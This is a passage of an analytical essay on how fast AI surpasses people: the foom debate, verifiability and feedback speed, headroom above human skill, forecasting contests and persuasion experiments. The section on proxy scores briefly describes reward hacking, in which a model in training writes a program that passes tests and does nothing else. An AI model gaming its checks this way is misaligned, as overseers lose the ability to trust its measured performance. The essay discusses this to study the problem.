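Yudkowsky had also drawn on human evolution. He thought that humans' better brain design explained most of the difference between what they and chimpanzees can do. Hanson replied that the improvement might have been a one-off that mattered because it let people accumulate culture. Peter McCluskey, another commenter on the forum copy, cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* in support of Hanson. Three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most kinds of intelligence test, and do better only at learning from others. This fits how language models became general, since they too got most of their knowledge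 from people.

Still, the need for human knowledge did little to prevent fast progress. The case against Yudkowsky depended on AI being slow to absorb what people know, but in a single training run a language model absorbs a large share of what people have written. It is also unclear whether such a model is simple, because its program is short but its billions of parameters contain what it learned from the text. Hanson was right that a broad system would need a great deal of detailed content, but he expected that people would have to assemble much of it piece by piece.

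AlphaGo Zero therefore showed more about how powerful simple designs can be than about where general ability comes from. Someone who took it as a model for general AI in 2017 might have expected progress through self-play in increasingly rich simulated worlds. Instead, developers first trained models on human text and later added reinforcement learning on tasks whose results could be checked.

### Who predicted better?

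*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 forum post, went through about 700 pages of the debate and compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since. It gave each point to the man whose view made the outcome less surprising.

| Prediction, as Yudkowsky would put it | Who did better | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Language models overtook it without using it |
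| AI will arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky | AI progressed quickly and brain copying hardly at all |
| AIs won't easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Developers reuse parts of trained networks in other systems |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson | A better transformer helps with text, speech and images |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Most progress since 2012 relied on far more computing power |
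| Human content matters little with the right architecture | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero supports it, language models count against it |
| Simple architectures will generalize widely | Unclear | Yudkowsky may not have clearly predicted this in the debate |

The overall verdict was that Hanson did a little better. Yudkowsky's worst miss was his guess that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996.

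Several commenters disagreed with the scoring. One argued that language models are bad at sharing what they have learned, because averaging the parameters of two models only works if they began their training together, and companies usually train new models from scratch. Others replied that models can share in other ways, such as by training one on another's answers. On computing power, commenters pointed out that algorithms had also improved. Between 2012 and 2020 they became about 44 times more efficient on one standard test, which was probably a bigger gain than the fall in the price of computing. But the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, so the post's verdict seems right.

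A more serious objection was that Hanson's general view should have made him doubt that deep learning would work at all, and that scoring separate predictions hides this. Another commenter thought it was clear only that, in broad terms, Yudkowsky was right that very general designs would work and that AI would arrive fairly soon, and that Hanson was right about the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. This is probably the fairest summary. Most of the points Hanson won are about whether progress stays inside one project, which matters for foom but is weak evidence about whether a simple method can produce general ability.

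A later review of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* was more sceptical. If people still disagree about whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, the reviewer wrote, it may have been "astrology the whole time". This applies particularly to the last row of the table. Yudkowsky later remembered arguing that people can design cars despite having no special brain area for it, but the post reports searching the debate for this argument and not finding it.

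David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is now trying to build general AI without relying on human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that Silver's London company raised $1.1 billion in April and plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has invested in the company, says the company aims to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. If this approach works, Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero will look much better. Silver's team will first have to find a substitute for the rules of Go, which let AlphaGo Zero learn after every game whether it had won.

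## The objection that these fields have cheap feedback and clear goals

Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold and the language models that prove theorems had a clear goal and a reliable score to learn from. Many sceptics think this explains all the superhuman results. They think AI has surpassed the best people only in fields where learning is unusually easy, so the results mostly reflect features of those fields.

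The objection can hold even if AI is strong. One theory is that AI can surpass people only where a computer can score its attempts. Another is that AI will eventually surpass people at nearly everything, but will do so first in the easily scored fields. Both theories predict superhuman results in chess, Go, protein structure, programming contests and formal proof, so the results so far give little reason to prefer either one.

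### What the easy fields have in common

A *feedback loop* is the cycle of trying something, getting a score and adjusting. Five properties made this cycle work well in the fields where AI has done best.

These fields have fixed goals. In chess, for example, the rules define checkmate, so a program can always determine whether it won. Without a fixed goal, a learner can't tell whether a change made it better, and more practice doesn't help.

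Trials in these fields are fast and cheap. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours. Slow trials slow down learning because it usually happens in rounds, each building on the results of earlier ones.

Scoring is automatic and correct. Human judges are slower and less consistent, and inconsistency is surprisingly costly. Suppose method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B 50%. With a conventional statistical test, it takes about 400 trials of each to detect the difference reliably. AlphaGo Zero played that many games in about 20 seconds. Now suppose the judge is right only 60% of the time. Method A will appear to succeed in

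$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

or 52% of trials, while B stays at 50%. The gap is a fifth as large, so detecting it takes about 5² = 25 times as many trials, or 10,000 of each.

A system can fail in these fields without hurting anyone. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and Silver and colleagues describe it as still capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner, after three hours of training. A system that can do harm has to be fairly good before it starts, and it can't freely try options that look bad, even though a few might turn out to be improvements.

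The rules in these fields stay the same. AlphaGo Zero played its last game under the same rules as its first, so everything it had learned still applied. In business or politics, other people respond to what a learner does, and experience from five years ago may be misleading.

AI can succeed in a field that lacks one of these properties if people have already produced a substitute. AlphaFold could learn from decades of laboratory measurements, but few other fields have an archive like that.

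### When experience teaches people

Psychologists arrived at a similar list by studying human experts. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about whether to trust expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed. Intuition becomes skilled only when the environment contains reliable regularities and the person has had long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

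A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse because such signs exist and the feedback comes quickly. Stock prices already reflect public information, so a trader can't learn to pick stocks from it. People can still learn a skill when chance affects the results. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because better decisions reliably improve a player's odds, even though good players lose many hands.

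A 1992 review by James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experience had produced real skill. Chess masters, mathematicians, physicists, test pilots and livestock judges, among others, had become skilled. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, because they get good feedback on some of their tasks and not on others. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud.

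Chess and mathematics, two of AI's clearest successes, are both on the list of professions where people learn well, which fits the objection. But the other list, of professions where people learn poorly, weakens any claim that human experts will stay ahead of AI in the remaining fields. Poor feedback holds people back too, so a machine could learn little and still do better. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of 136 studies that compared people's predictions with those of simple formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were better in 63 studies and people in only 8, with no real difference in the rest. Their advantage came largely from consistency. But the formulas needed records of past outcomes, and many of their predictions were still wrong, so outperforming experts in such a field may be a modest achievement.

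Some environments give plenty of feedback that teaches the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these *wicked* and gave the example of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. The doctor felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid and was always right, because he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands.

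Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the idea more precise by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they apply what they learned. They call an environment *kind* if the two match apart from random error, and *wicked* if they differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires people by their test scores never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If the people she hires get excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. If the local university lowers its standards, her records will no longer represent the people who apply. More records like these wouldn't correct any of the errors.

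AI systems make the same mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Even Go isn't a perfectly kind learning environment. KataGo learned by playing copies of itself, then lost to an adversary that played differently from all of them.

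### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the observation about feedback into a rule about training. He starts from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier or much harder than producing one. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only seconds to check. Finding out whether a diet improves people's health takes years, even if it was invented in seconds.

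Verifier's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five criteria for verifiability, which sort some familiar examples as follows:

| Criterion | Go | Proof in Lean | New drug | Legal strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as a good result | yes | yes | mostly | no |
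| Checking one result takes seconds | yes | usually | no, often a year or more | no |
| Many checks can run at once | yes | yes | only with enough patients | only with enough lawyers |
| The score closely tracks quality | yes | yes, for correctness | fairly well in a large trial | poorly |
| The score ranks results by how good they are | yes, over many games | no, a proof passes or fails | yes | lawyers would disagree |

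Failing to meet the last criterion matters least. Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score, and language models learned to prove theorems that way.

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made nearly the same argument in November 2025, calling verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well. His conditions, quoted in Willison (2025), add that the environment must be *resettable*, so that the learner can start a new attempt. A poker program, for example, can replay a hand with a different decision and see what would have happened. A company that merges with a rival can't go back and try staying independent, so it never learns how much the merger helped.

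As evidence for the law, Wei notes that almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four criteria and that AI has solved most of them. This is good evidence that AI can learn verifiable tasks but poor evidence that it can't learn others, because, as Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to score is unlikely to become popular. The word "proportional" is also loose, since nobody has measured verifiability on a scale.

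Language models also seem to be an exception. They learned to summarize reports and give passable advice, although nobody has an automatic score for good advice. Instead, they were scored automatically on predicting the next word of text that people had written. That score rewards writing what people would write. It can bring a model close to human skill in almost any field that people write about, but it isn't obvious how it could take the model much beyond the best people in that field. The objection is therefore much stronger against superhuman performance on open-ended tasks than against competent performance.

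### Three feedback budgets

Three examples show how much the supply of feedback varies.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run produced 4.9 million games in about three days, or 19 a second. At 0.4 seconds per move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once. Silver and colleagues updated the network's parameters 700,000 times, or nearly three times a second.

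Driverless cars also collect a lot of experience. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which Waymo (2026) equates to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the average human driver would have had on similar roads. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which is 55 fewer than the average human driver would have had, a 95% reduction.

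Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is one per 90 million miles. Earlier in the year Waymo was driving just over 4 million miles a week, so it would have a serious crash about once every five months. Human drivers covering the same distance would have nearly one a week. As the cars improve, serious crashes, the outcome that matters most, become too rare to learn much from.

This also makes changes to the software hard to test. If serious crashes happen at random at an average rate of $r$ per million miles, the chance of driving $m$ million miles without one is $e^{-rm}$. The human rate is 0.21. To be 95% confident that a new version has a lower rate, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, because $e^{-0.21 \times 14.3}$ is about 0.05. Its cars drive that far in less than a month. Showing with the same confidence that the new version is at least as safe as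 Waymo's own record would take about 270 million miles, which is as far as the cars had driven in total. In practice, developers rely on minor crashes, near misses and simulated driving, which are much more plentiful.

Drug development is even slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the molecule. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company had taken 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a candidate drug, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Clinical Research News, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

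In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the Phase 3 trial, usually the last large test before approval. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Its main measure is the annual decline in how much air patients can breathe out after a full breath (Respiratory Therapy). The company dosed the first patient in September, and in its announcement that month the lead investigator estimated that approval would take three to four years if things went well. Recruiting patients causes a lot of the delay in such trials. The previous trial took 16 months to enrol and follow 71 patients, though each took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks.

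| | AlphaGo Zero's first run | Waymo | Rentosertib, Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 4.9 million games | 271 million driverless miles | 320 patients for a year each |
| Outcome that matters most | winning | serious crashes | slower loss of lung capacity |
| How often that outcome gives an answer | 19 times a second | about once in five months | once |

The units aren't strictly comparable, because a mile of driving contains many small decisions and a drug trial also produces information about side effects and dosage. But the differences are enormous for the question each developer most wants to answer.

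### Why trials stay slow where mistakes are costly

Faster computers would not change the last two columns much. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in consequential fields the outside world limits the speed of learning. They point out that driverless cars improved through something like self-play. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which gave developers better data, which led to better cars. AlphaZero completed this process in hours, but cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before.

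To illustrate this limit, suppose a self-driving car company can safely drive ten times as far in each round of testing as in the last, and each round takes two years. Going from a thousand miles to 100 million would take five rounds, or ten years, even if the software learned everything it could from each round in an afternoon.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument beyond driving. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are much less serious than crashes, but still too serious for companies to let an AI learn by making thousands of them. Much of an organization's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it on the job, separately in each sector or even each organization, and privacy rules may prevent it from combining the lessons. And to go beyond what people already know about medicine or economic policy, an AI would probably have to experiment on people. Narayanan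 and Kapoor expect societies won't let such experiments grow quickly, and think societies shouldn't.

The point about experiments is the most convincing of these. Unwritten knowledge is a weaker barrier. New employees learn a lot of it within months by watching and asking questions, and an AI could do the same. Copies of one model working in a thousand companies might learn faster than any employee, if the companies agreed to share what the copies learned.

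### How far better data efficiency helps

The AI Futures Project thinks that these limits apply to current AI, not to learning in general. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. If AI needs far more, the reason is probably poor *data efficiency*, which means it learns less from each piece of experience. Data efficiency has been improving, and the group expects more computing power, better algorithms and AI's own contributions to research to improve it further. It sees no reason for this to stop at the human level, especially since people vary greatly in how quickly they learn.

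A teenager who practices for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour drives 600 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven about 450,000 times as far. This comparison overstates how much more practice Waymo needed, because most of its miles were paid trips by a system that could already drive, and because a teenager with 20 hours of practice is a much more dangerous driver. It also leaves out the 16 years the teenager spent learning what pedestrians, bicycles and wet roads are like before starting to drive. That earlier learning supports the AI Futures Project's position, because a learner that brings enough knowledge from elsewhere may need little practice in a new field, and general-purpose models bring a great deal.

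The reply therefore deals well with the claim that AI will always need millions of trials. It does less for fields where a single trial takes a long time. If a project needs $n$ rounds of experiment, one after another, and each takes time $d$, then the total time is

$$T = n \times d$$

Better data efficiency reduces the number of rounds, $n$, but not the length of each round, $d$. Suppose a drug programme needs eight rounds of 18 months, which is 12 years. An AI that needs only two rounds would finish in three years. But even an AI that designs the right drug at the first attempt needs one round to show that it works. That round takes 18 months unless the AI relies on an earlier sign of success, such as lung function after 12 weeks, which gives a less reliable answer.

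Data efficiency also doesn't protect a learner from a wicked environment. The typhoid doctor learned very efficiently from the evidence he had, and a faster learner in his place would have become wrongly confident sooner. He needed different evidence, for example from patients whose tongues he hadn't touched.

The AI Futures Project treats knowledge about society as a skill like any other, and asks how efficient an AI would have to be to learn something useful from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. Most of those conversations don't include outcomes. Someone who asks how to handle a difficult employee, for example, rarely comes back a year later to report what happened. The small fraction that do include outcomes might still be enough, if developers can find them and if the people who come back resemble the people who don't.

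So the reply shows that there is no reason to expect the limit on learning speed to be at the human level. AI could also need far fewer experiments than a human team and reach conclusions sooner. But the reply doesn't show that learning in slow fields could approach the speed of learning in Go.

### Tasks without a clear goal

Slow feedback and an unclear goal are different problems, though a task can have both. The rentosertib trial has a clear goal but slow feedback. An accurate enough computer model of the human lung would give the answer in minutes. Simulation can help people in the same way. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people who usually get probability problems wrong gave quite accurate answers after watching many simulated outcomes.

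A perfect simulator of a country's schools could show how every possible policy would affect test scores, teachers' pay, children's happiness and the gap between rich and poor. Nobody would have to wait ten years for the results, but the goal would still be unclear because people would disagree about which result was best.

The philosopher Toby Ord found a version of this problem in mathematics, the field where AI is scored most strictly. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), he argued that proof is only part of the work, because somebody first has to choose a statement worth proving. More statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that proved each true statement in a microsecond would never reach most of the interesting ones. Recognizing interesting statements wouldn't solve this, because the machine would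 still have to look at them all.

Searching every possible line of text for good mathematical questions would be hopeless. With 50 symbols, there are 50^80, or about 10^136, possible 80-character lines. If only one in 10^40 meant something, there would still be 10^96 left, and checking one every microsecond since the universe began would have covered fewer than 10^24. Mathematicians must therefore have some way of going almost straight to the good questions. Ord points out that there is no benchmark for this ability, no good training data and no verifiable reward. Unless models picked it up from reading mathematics or practising proofs, it is hard to see where they would have got it.

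He also tries to measure how much of the work is in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the yes-or-no question behind it contains 199, and the answer supplies the last one. This shows that a question can contain a lot of information, but information isn't the same as difficulty. Anyone can write a random 200-bit statement in seconds, but mathematicians have worked for over 160 years on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the answer is a single bit.

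OpenAI's October release came after Ord's essay but doesn't contradict it, because mathematicians had posed the problems and OpenAI chose them. Long proofs still give some reason to think that models can learn part of the skill of posing good questions. To prove a hard theorem, a model has to invent intermediate claims and decide which are worth pursuing, and training rewards those choices if the proof succeeds. This teaches a model to pose questions that help it reach a known target, but may not teach it to open up new fields such as probability theory, which Ord considers the most important work in mathematics.

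Ord notes that the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry could have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. Evidently people also find it very hard to learn to come up with ideas like these. Ord says there was very little evidence about whether AI can do it, and he doesn't claim that it can't.

### When the score stands in for the goal

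The usual answer to an unclear goal is to train on a proxy measure, but a system can score well on a proxy without achieving the goal. Go doesn't have this problem because winning is the goal. Keles, who writes about checking software, notes that automatic tests cover only the facts that somebody chose to state, and that two people wouldn't write the same tests for the same system.

People also substitute easy questions for hard ones. In Kahneman and Klein's example, people guess a student's university grades after hearing that she could read fluently at four. Most pick a grade as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related.

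Searching hard for a high score makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 business plans and a company picks the one that scores best on a measure equal to true quality plus random error, each varying by the same amount. On average, the chosen plan scores 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the typical plan, but its true quality is only 2.3 above, so half of its apparent advantage is error. The company has still done well, since even a perfect measure would have found a plan only 3.2 above average. But this assumes that the errors are random and never very large. A model in training can learn to produce the errors, for example by writing a program that passes the tests and does nothing else. The score can then keep rising while quality stalls or falls.

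Strict checkers such as Lean leave almost no room for this kind of cheating, but they too can measure only part of what people want. *Epistemic Value of Proof* traces the expectation that AI will outpace mathematicians, as it outpaced Go and chess players, to the idea that correctness is the ultimate goal of a proof. Mathematicians also want a proof to help them understand why a theorem is true. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed Lean's check but did not give them that understanding.

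## How much room there is above human performance

Slow feedback limits how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in many fields the best people are already nearly as good as anyone could be, which would limit even an AI that learned instantly. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult can play it perfectly. Chess had a lot, but people found out how much only by building engines that kept improving after beating the best human players.

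### The speed argument and two predictions

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute chess engines' success to speed. Fast calculation matters so much in chess that a person working with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. They think few real tasks are like this, because most work doesn't need long high-speed calculations or quick reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the rest.

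In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect many fields to have a high *irreducible error*, or "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", and they think people are already close to that limit. Even an ideal forecaster would call some elections wrong, because late events and chance help decide them.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

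The condition about self-interest excludes most existing tests of persuasion. Researchers often just ask people whether they believe a claim after talking to an AI, and people lose nothing by changing their answer. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one study in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They don't think this is much evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, since people often give to charity anyway.

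They also admit that the predictions need more precision. It isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor *calibration* in forecasting (a calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time). That allowance could settle the argument either way. If an AI wins people over by never getting tired of answering them, that could count as a trivial advantage or as superhuman persuasion.

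### Why the limit might not be at the human level

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It also doubts that there is a fixed human level. The best forecaster in a city of a million will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred, and better methods keep raising the standard. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters' accuracy around 1985 and eventually identified a small group of *superforecasters*, who consistently did better than everyone else. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone looking for the limit of human forecasting in 1980 would probably have chosen professional pundits, and someone looking in 2010 would probably have chosen a single superforecaster.

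The group also argues that evolution did not select humans for the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had reached it.

The evolutionary argument is good, but the history can't show how much room is left. Sprinters also keep breaking records, yet the men's 100-metre record only fell from 9.95 seconds to 9.58 between 1968 and 2009. Each new record proved that the previous one wasn't the limit, but such small steps suggest that human legs are close to their limit, which doesn't apply to a car. Irreducible error would constrain a machine too, because it comes from the thing being predicted. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room for improvement.

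### The Brier score and what "irreducible" depends on

The *Brier score* makes this more precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the irreducible error, and $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for giving the wrong probability.

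Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who says 60% expects 0.21 + 0.1² = 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% expects 0.25. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the 0.21 that nobody can avoid. This is why skilled forecasters' scores are often so close together, and it is the best reason to take Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting seriously.

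But the 70% describes a group of similar-looking cases. Suppose half of them really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and a careful reader could tell them apart, perhaps from a local-language newspaper. The expected scores are then 0.09 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, which average 0.17. Better information has lowered the floor from 0.21 to 0.17, a gain of 0.04, which is four times what the person who said 60% could gain by switching to 70%.

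Error is irreducible only relative to some body of information. A forecaster can be perfect given what she has read and still do worse than someone who has read more. Reading can't supply information that doesn't exist yet at the time of the forecast, but a very fast reader could have a real advantage in using information that was available but that nobody had time to find.

### Forecasting bots against professionals

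Metaculus has the most direct test. It compares ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), picked for their records on the site, with a team of the ten best AI bots. It chooses the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so luck on the scored questions can't get a bot onto the team. In spring 2026, both teams forecast the same 99 scored questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

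For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, Metaculus calculates the bots' score as

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}\right)$$

Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots forecast 60%, the Pros forecast 70%, and the event happens, the bots score about −15.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
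|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, estimated from the p-value |

In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros clearly beat the bots, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. The bots' score of −20 means, roughly, that they gave a 57% probability to outcomes that the Pros gave 70% and that did occur. A year later there was almost no gap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which is consistent with the two teams being equally good. The change since spring is also too small to be meaningful.

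Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. The top bots do better as a team, but adding weak ones lowers the team's score. A team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

This is close to the test that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction requires, because the humans are trained, work as a team and can use tools. The prediction has held so far, since the bots haven't outperformed the Pros. However, the questions cover much more than geopolitics, including Tesla's car deliveries and the price of petrol, where looking things up may matter more than political judgement.

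### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, published before the latest results, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI systems would match them in November 2026. By the formula above, a forecaster who was 13 percentage points off on every question would trail a perfect forecaster by the same amount.

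Parity seems to have come a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first model to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often involve one-off events, so they probably test judgement better than ForecastBench's other questions, which are generated automatically from sources such as economic data series.

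The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams, so ForecastBench is a poorer test of it than Metaculus.

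Good Judgment also gives an example of superforecasters beating both a market and an AI. Before the US Federal Reserve's decision in September 2025, they put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. They were right, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 Brier points worse, so this one case is very little evidence. A more important complaint is that AI systems may copy the market. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it could see. A system that mostly repeats the market's price will be about as good as the market, whatever the irreducible error is.

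Open contests support the same conclusion as Metaculus's own test. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* interprets this as a statistical tie. As of 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, but he describes these contests as more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

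### Why a tie can't identify a ceiling

These results have two possible explanations. The Pros may already be near the irreducible error, in which case the bots would catch up and then stop improving relative to them. Or the limit may be much further away, and the bots would tie with the Pros for a while before passing them.

Chess went through a period of close matches between people and machines. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in 2003. Those draws could have suggested that people and machines had both reached the limit of chess, but in 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ to ½. Forecasting may not follow the same path, but a couple of close seasons can't show whether it will.

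Small leads are also hard to detect in forecasting. In the spring, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a one-point margin would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen seasons. If AI becomes only slightly better than the Pros, proving it could take years.

There is some evidence that at least one team falls short of the best possible forecasts. Two forecasters who made the best use of all available information would give the same probabilities, but the Pros and bots gave different ones. The spring confidence interval implies that their scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, roughly the difference between forecasting 60% and 50%. On any question where the teams disagreed, at least one must have missed the best forecast. This doesn't prove that there is much room for improvement,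 because errors of ten percentage points lower the average score only slightly. It does mean that the teams tied because their errors were similar in size, not because both forecast perfectly.

De Neufville says that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can read, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability. Several of these problems look fixable. A forecaster that ties with professionals even though it can't open some of the relevant pages probably has room to improve.

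He also disputes the claim that speed doesn't matter. He argues that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do the analysis. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. In the Brier example, this kind of reading lowered the floor from 0.21 to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasting doesn't need fast reactions, but it does benefit from more reading than people have time to do.

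### Persuasion against expert humans

AI has a clear win over humans in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had a neutral chat about something else.

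The human persuaders included debating champions, who chose the policies they expected to argue best. They did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
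|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Averages can hide an exceptional person, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best of the 275 people was still 4 points behind the AI. Coaching led the debaters to use 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was too small to rule out chance.

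The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of under 2 points.

This result only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI didn't seem to know better than a champion debater what to say in 50 words, so people may be near the limit of that narrower skill. But Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion as an example of a field where speed is irrelevant, and here speed and volume accounted for the whole gap. Nobody has to slow an AI down outside an experiment, though its lead might shrink in spoken conversation, because a listener can't take in 300 words at a glance.

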